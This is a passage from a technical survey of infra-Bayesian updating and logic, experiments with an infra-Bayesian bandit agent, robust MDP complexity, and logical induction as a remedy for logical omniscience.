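When the agent learns something, the obvious method is to condition every measure in the set, but Kosoy points out that this isn't dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent may abandon a plan it had judged best. Suppose the household keeps two measures. Under μ1, exactly one parcel arrives. Under μ2, either two parcels or none arrive, each with probability 1/2. The shop pays the household 1 if none arrives. If the courier rings, which means something has arrived, the household can choose between a certain payment of 0.4 and a ticket that pays 1 if there is exactly one parcel.

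| | Under μ1 | Under μ2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the ticket | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plan the payment | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After the ring, ticket | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the ring, payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the courier comes, the household prefers the ticket plan, because under μ2 the shop's money makes up for the losing ticket. After the courier rings, the household conditions both measures and prefers the payment. The plan already accounted for the ring, so the ring should not have changed the household's preference.

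Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by giving each measure a memory of the worlds that the agent has ruled out. Aryal and colleagues describe the basic object, an affine measure, as a probability measure μ with a scale λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0. Its value for a gamble f is

λ·E_μ(f) + b

where E_μ is the ordinary expected value under μ. The agent keeps a set of these evaluators, and the value of f is the lowest value that any of them gives. After an observation, the agent updates each evaluator in two steps:

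1. Keep only the part of the measure on the worlds that are still possible, without scaling it up.
2. Add to the offset whatever the ruled-out worlds contributed to the expected payoff.

Finally, the agent rescales the whole set so that the constant gambles 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1.

In the example, μ1 gives f the value f(w1) after the ring. For μ2, the remaining world w2 contributes ½f(w2) and the ruled-out world w3 contributes ½·1, so the value is ½f(w2) + ½. No rescaling is needed, because the lower of the two values is already 0 for the constant gamble 0 and 1 for the constant gamble 1. The value of the ticket is now 1/2 and the value of the payment is 0.4, as in the original plan.

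The resulting value function breaks some of the axioms for lower expectation. Let f be the ticket, worth 1 at w1 and 0 at w2. The two evaluators give it 1 and 1/2, so its value is 1/2. Half a ticket, ½f, gets 1/2 from both evaluators, so its value is also 1/2, whereas positive homogeneity (E8) requires 1/4. Superadditivity (E6) fails too, since the values of two half tickets sum to 1 but the two together have value 1/2. Adding the constant ½ to f gives a gamble with value 3/4, whereas E7 requires 1. Monotonicity (E5) still holds, as does concavity, which means that the value of a weighted average of two gambles is at least the weighted average of their values.

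These failures are less strange than they look. Halving the ticket halves the payoffs at w1 and w2 but leaves the shop's payment at w3 unchanged, so there is no reason for the total to halve. If we go back to the original two measures and write out whole plans as gambles, we get an ordinary lower expectation. The ticket plan is (p∧¬q) + ¬p and the payment plan, multiplied by 5 to clear the fractions, is 2p + 5¬p. The household's preference is then the expectation formula

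5e((p∧¬q) + ¬p) > e(2p + 5¬p)

with the values 5/2 and 2. Rescaling does not change the order of the options, so an agent that can list its plans in advance can state its infra-Bayesian preferences in Halpern and Pucella's language. It cannot do this with formulas about the gamble f alone, because they omit the payoff at the world it has ruled out.

The main objection is to this same dependence on ruled-out worlds. Two households could have the same evidence about the parcels and the same options after the ring, yet choose differently because only one would have received money in a case that did not happen. Kosoy regards such choices as correct, and gives an example called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that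 would pay expects to gain $499,950, while an agent that would refuse expects nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, standard decision theories recommend refusing. The offset keeps the million in the calculation, so an infra-Bayesian agent pays. Whether this is a merit depends on whether a rational agent should carry out the plan that was best beforehand even when it would now lose nothing by deviating.

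### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. It handles one-step decisions with finitely many outcomes. Its belief state combines two kinds of uncertainty. If the agent has probabilities for several hypotheses, it averages the evaluators with those probabilities as weights. If it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it puts all the evaluators in one set and uses their minimum. The program stores only the evaluators at the corners of the set, because the others never affect the minimum. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. With a single evaluator, the agent matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly in four slot-machine problems.

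On the two arms described above, the agent pulls arm 2 every time and is sure of an average payoff of at least 0.4. It does so even if arm 1 has paid more so far, because an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive. The experiment compares this agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one corner of the permitted range. Some of these Bayesian agents pull arm 1. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also pull arm 2, since that prior gives arms 1 and 2 expected payoffs of 0.5 and 0.6. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior that the bounds do not supply, but it gives no evidence that sensible priors do worse.

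In the trap experiment, the agent has to learn about two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents it is compared with also start with a probability that the world is risky. The "greedy" Bayesian agents always choose the arm with the highest current expected value.

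| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian prior for "risky" | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian agent that explores by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs) did hardly better with the badly wrong prior. Its median regret was 595.2.

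The figures fit 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. One such pull then adds 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6 to regret on average, which equals the median regret of the infra-Bayesian agent. In safe worlds, the agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times, adding 0.4 to its regret each time.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Once a greedy Bayesian has identified the better-paying arm, it avoids that arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%, since 0.7 − 10·0.04 = 0.3. The Bayesian agent in the third row started at 1%, and a run of pulls without a catastrophe gave it little reason to change its mind. A Bayesian that started at 50% would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The worst-case rule protects an agent that is wrongly confident the world is safe, but causes a permanent loss when the world is safe.

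A further test used a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box always holds 1, and an opaque box holds 10 if a predictor predicts that the agent will take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. The agent did not have to learn anything, because the program gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

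Newcomb's problem doesn't fit the two preference formulas, because in both, X and Y are gambles under the same measure of uncertainty. The probability that the opaque box is full depends on the action, so an agent needs a separate measure for each action, and e(X−Y) has no clear meaning.

Choices over many steps are harder. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, study whether an agent can guarantee a given expected reward as it moves between states while an adversary picks the probabilities of each move from a given set. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a two-player game with chance moves. If the agent always sees the current state and later rewards count for less, the problem is as hard as solving "simple stochastic games", a problem in both NP and coNP for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. If the agent sees only part of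 the state, no algorithm can solve the problem for total reward over unlimited time or for long-run average reward. With a fixed number of steps, it is decidable but PSPACE-hard. The NP-completeness of the expectation logic therefore gives little indication of how hard it is to act on lower expectations over a long period.

### A logic whose statements are sets of measures

Kosoy has also proposed a logic based on these ideas, described most fully in the online article *Infra-Bayesian Logic*. A formula in Halpern and Pucella's language is true or false of a structure that contains a set of measures, whereas a statement in infra-Bayesian logic about some quantity denotes a set of measures. The set must be closed and convex, each member must have a total mass of at most 1, and whenever the set contains a measure it must also contain every smaller one. For finitely many worlds, each such set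 consists of the measures that satisfy some list of upper bounds on the expected values of non-negative gambles, so a statement in this logic is close to a collection of expectation inequalities.

The conjunction of two statements is the intersection of their sets, so a measure must meet both lists of bounds. The disjunction is the smallest convex set that contains both, which makes "or" much weaker than usual. For example, let H be certainty of heads, T certainty of tails and F a fair coin, each with all smaller measures included. The fair coin is an equal mixture of certain heads and certain tails, so it belongs to "H or T", and "F and (H or T)" equals F. But "F and H" contains only measures with a mass of at most 1/2 on heads and none on tails, and "F and T" is the same with heads and tails swapped. Any mixture of these has a total mass of at most 1/2, so "(F and H) or (F and T)" does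 not contain the fair coin. The distributive law of classical logic therefore fails. The logic also has no implication that behaves in the usual way.

The logic is meant to describe hypotheses for a learning agent. In one example from the article, an action swaps two hidden states with a probability between 0.9 and 1. After taking the action twice, the agent is back in its starting state with a probability between 0.81 and 1, and the interval widens with every further step. An agent could write each such hypothesis as a short theory in the logic and give shorter theories more weight in its prior. This would be an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights computable hypotheses about its environment by their simplicity.

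So far only the first-order version works, and only for finite sets. The higher-order version, which would allow statements about statements, has no known semantics because conjunction is not always continuous. The statements "the quantity is exactly 0" and "the quantity is exactly 1/n" exclude each other for every n. As n grows, the second statement approaches the first, but the conjunction of the first with itself is not a contradiction. The article covers several repairs, including a broader class of maps and a different definition of the sets, but each breaks some other requirement. Nobody has given axioms and a completeness theorem for this logic comparable to those of the expectation logic.

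### Agents that overlook consequences

Every logic of expectation discussed so far is also open to the objection that it assumes logical omniscience. Monotonicity (E5) covers every valid inequality between gambles, however hard it is to recognise, so every tautology must have expected value 1 and logically equivalent propositions must have the same expected value. Deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology is coNP-complete, and no algorithm can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable, yet an agent whose expected values satisfy the axioms must already have solved all these problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises the assumption as "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs".

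The problem is clearest for facts that a person could work out but hasn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, and monotonicity requires a person to be at least as sure of the claim as of 1+1=2. Someone who has not calculated the digit and prices a bet on the claim at 0.10 breaks the axioms, although 0.10 seems the sensible price.

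One can defend the axioms as describing the prices to which a person's premises commit them, whether or not they have noticed. This defence works well when the logic is used to check an argument, but less well when it models an agent that must act before it has finished calculating. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that satisfying the laws of probability itself takes computation, so we cannot expect estimates made with limited resources to obey them. De Finetti's argument for coherence weakens in the same way, because a trader can exploit incoherent prices only if they can find the winning combination of bets.

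### Expected values of unsettled mathematical quantities

Garrabrant and colleagues turn that last observation into a definition. Each day, a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language such as arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and a share in the sentence pays 1 if it is true. Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices, each using a strategy computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems listed so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. This condition is weaker than de Finetti's coherence because it requires only that efficient strategies fail in the long run.

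Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the condition. The program lists all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and merges them into one trader, with less weight on those later in the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because the trades must vary continuously with the prices.

To define expected values, they start with a formula that provably picks out exactly one number between 0 and 1. An example is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise". Another is the output of a program that nobody has run yet. If X is such a quantity, its expected value on day n is

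E_n(X) = (1/n)·[P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)]

where P_n is the price on day n. This is a sum over levels, like the Choquet sum. On day 4, for instance, the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which gives an expected value of 2.4/4 = 0.6.

The more familiar method, multiplying each possible value by its probability, could give absurd results here because the reasoner may not have realised yet that X has only one value. It might give probability 0.9 both to "X is between 1/2 and 3/4" and to "X is between 3/4 and 1". Even counting each range at its lower end, the expected value would be 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125, although X is at most 1. The sum over levels always stays between 0 and 1.

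The prices in the day-4 example are still incoherent, because "X > 1/2" implies "X > 1/4" but has a higher price. A trader can sell the first at 0.7, buy the second at 0.6, and keep 0.1 with no risk. If the reasoner made such mistakes forever in a pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader using that program could make profits that grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making them, but it can still make one on any particular day.

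The familiar properties of expected values hold in the same delayed sense:

- **Convergence.** For each X, the expected value E_n(X) approaches a limit as n grows. In the limit the prices form a genuine probability measure over the consistent ways of completing the theory, and the limiting expectation is the ordinary expected value under it. The axioms E1 to E5 hold there.
- **Additivity.** Take three efficiently computable sequences of quantities with Zₙ provably equal to aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ, where the coefficients stay bounded. The difference between E_n(Zₙ) and aₙE_n(Xₙ) + bₙE_n(Yₙ) shrinks to zero.
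- **Indicators.** The difference between the expected value of a sentence's indicator and the sentence's price also shrinks to zero along any such sequence.
- **Bounds.** If every Xₙ in such a sequence is provably at least c, then any shortfall of E_n(Xₙ) below c shrinks to zero, often long before the proofs of the individual cases appear.

On a given day, however, the errors can be large. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a reasoner that has not yet learned how "and" works after 17 days. It could assign probability 0.12 to "φ and ψ" and 0.01 to ψ alone, which would make the conditional probability of φ given ψ 1,200 percent.

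The reasoner can make sensible estimates about facts that it cannot yet settle. For example, the Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digits of π at the positions it gives in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the probability that the nth one is a 7 approaches 10 percent. The expected value of the digit, divided by 10 to fit the scale, approaches 0.45. Each digit is a fixed number, and the reasoner's expected value for it eventually moves to that number, but until then the average is the best available estimate.

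Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and leave it unspecified, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for accurate prices. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price of φ. If φ is provable, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so for some threshold its price is eventually below the threshold on a day when a theorem's price would have to be above it. One of the two must happen, so the procedure would always give an answer. But no algorithm can decide provability in theories that can describe computations, so no such function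 exists.

The program sets prices for all sentences and also cannot spend more computation on the one that matters for a decision. An agent that must choose today therefore cannot tell from the guarantees above whether its current estimate of e(X) − e(Y) even has the right sign.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) starts from decisions instead. The agents face a long series of choices, which may include bets on digits of π and games against other agents. Hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. Such an agent learns to value lotteries at their expected reward, whether the outcome is random or only looks random to an agent with limited computing power. The theory thus derives expected values from the agent's record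 of rewards, without requiring the agent to know which propositions are equivalent.
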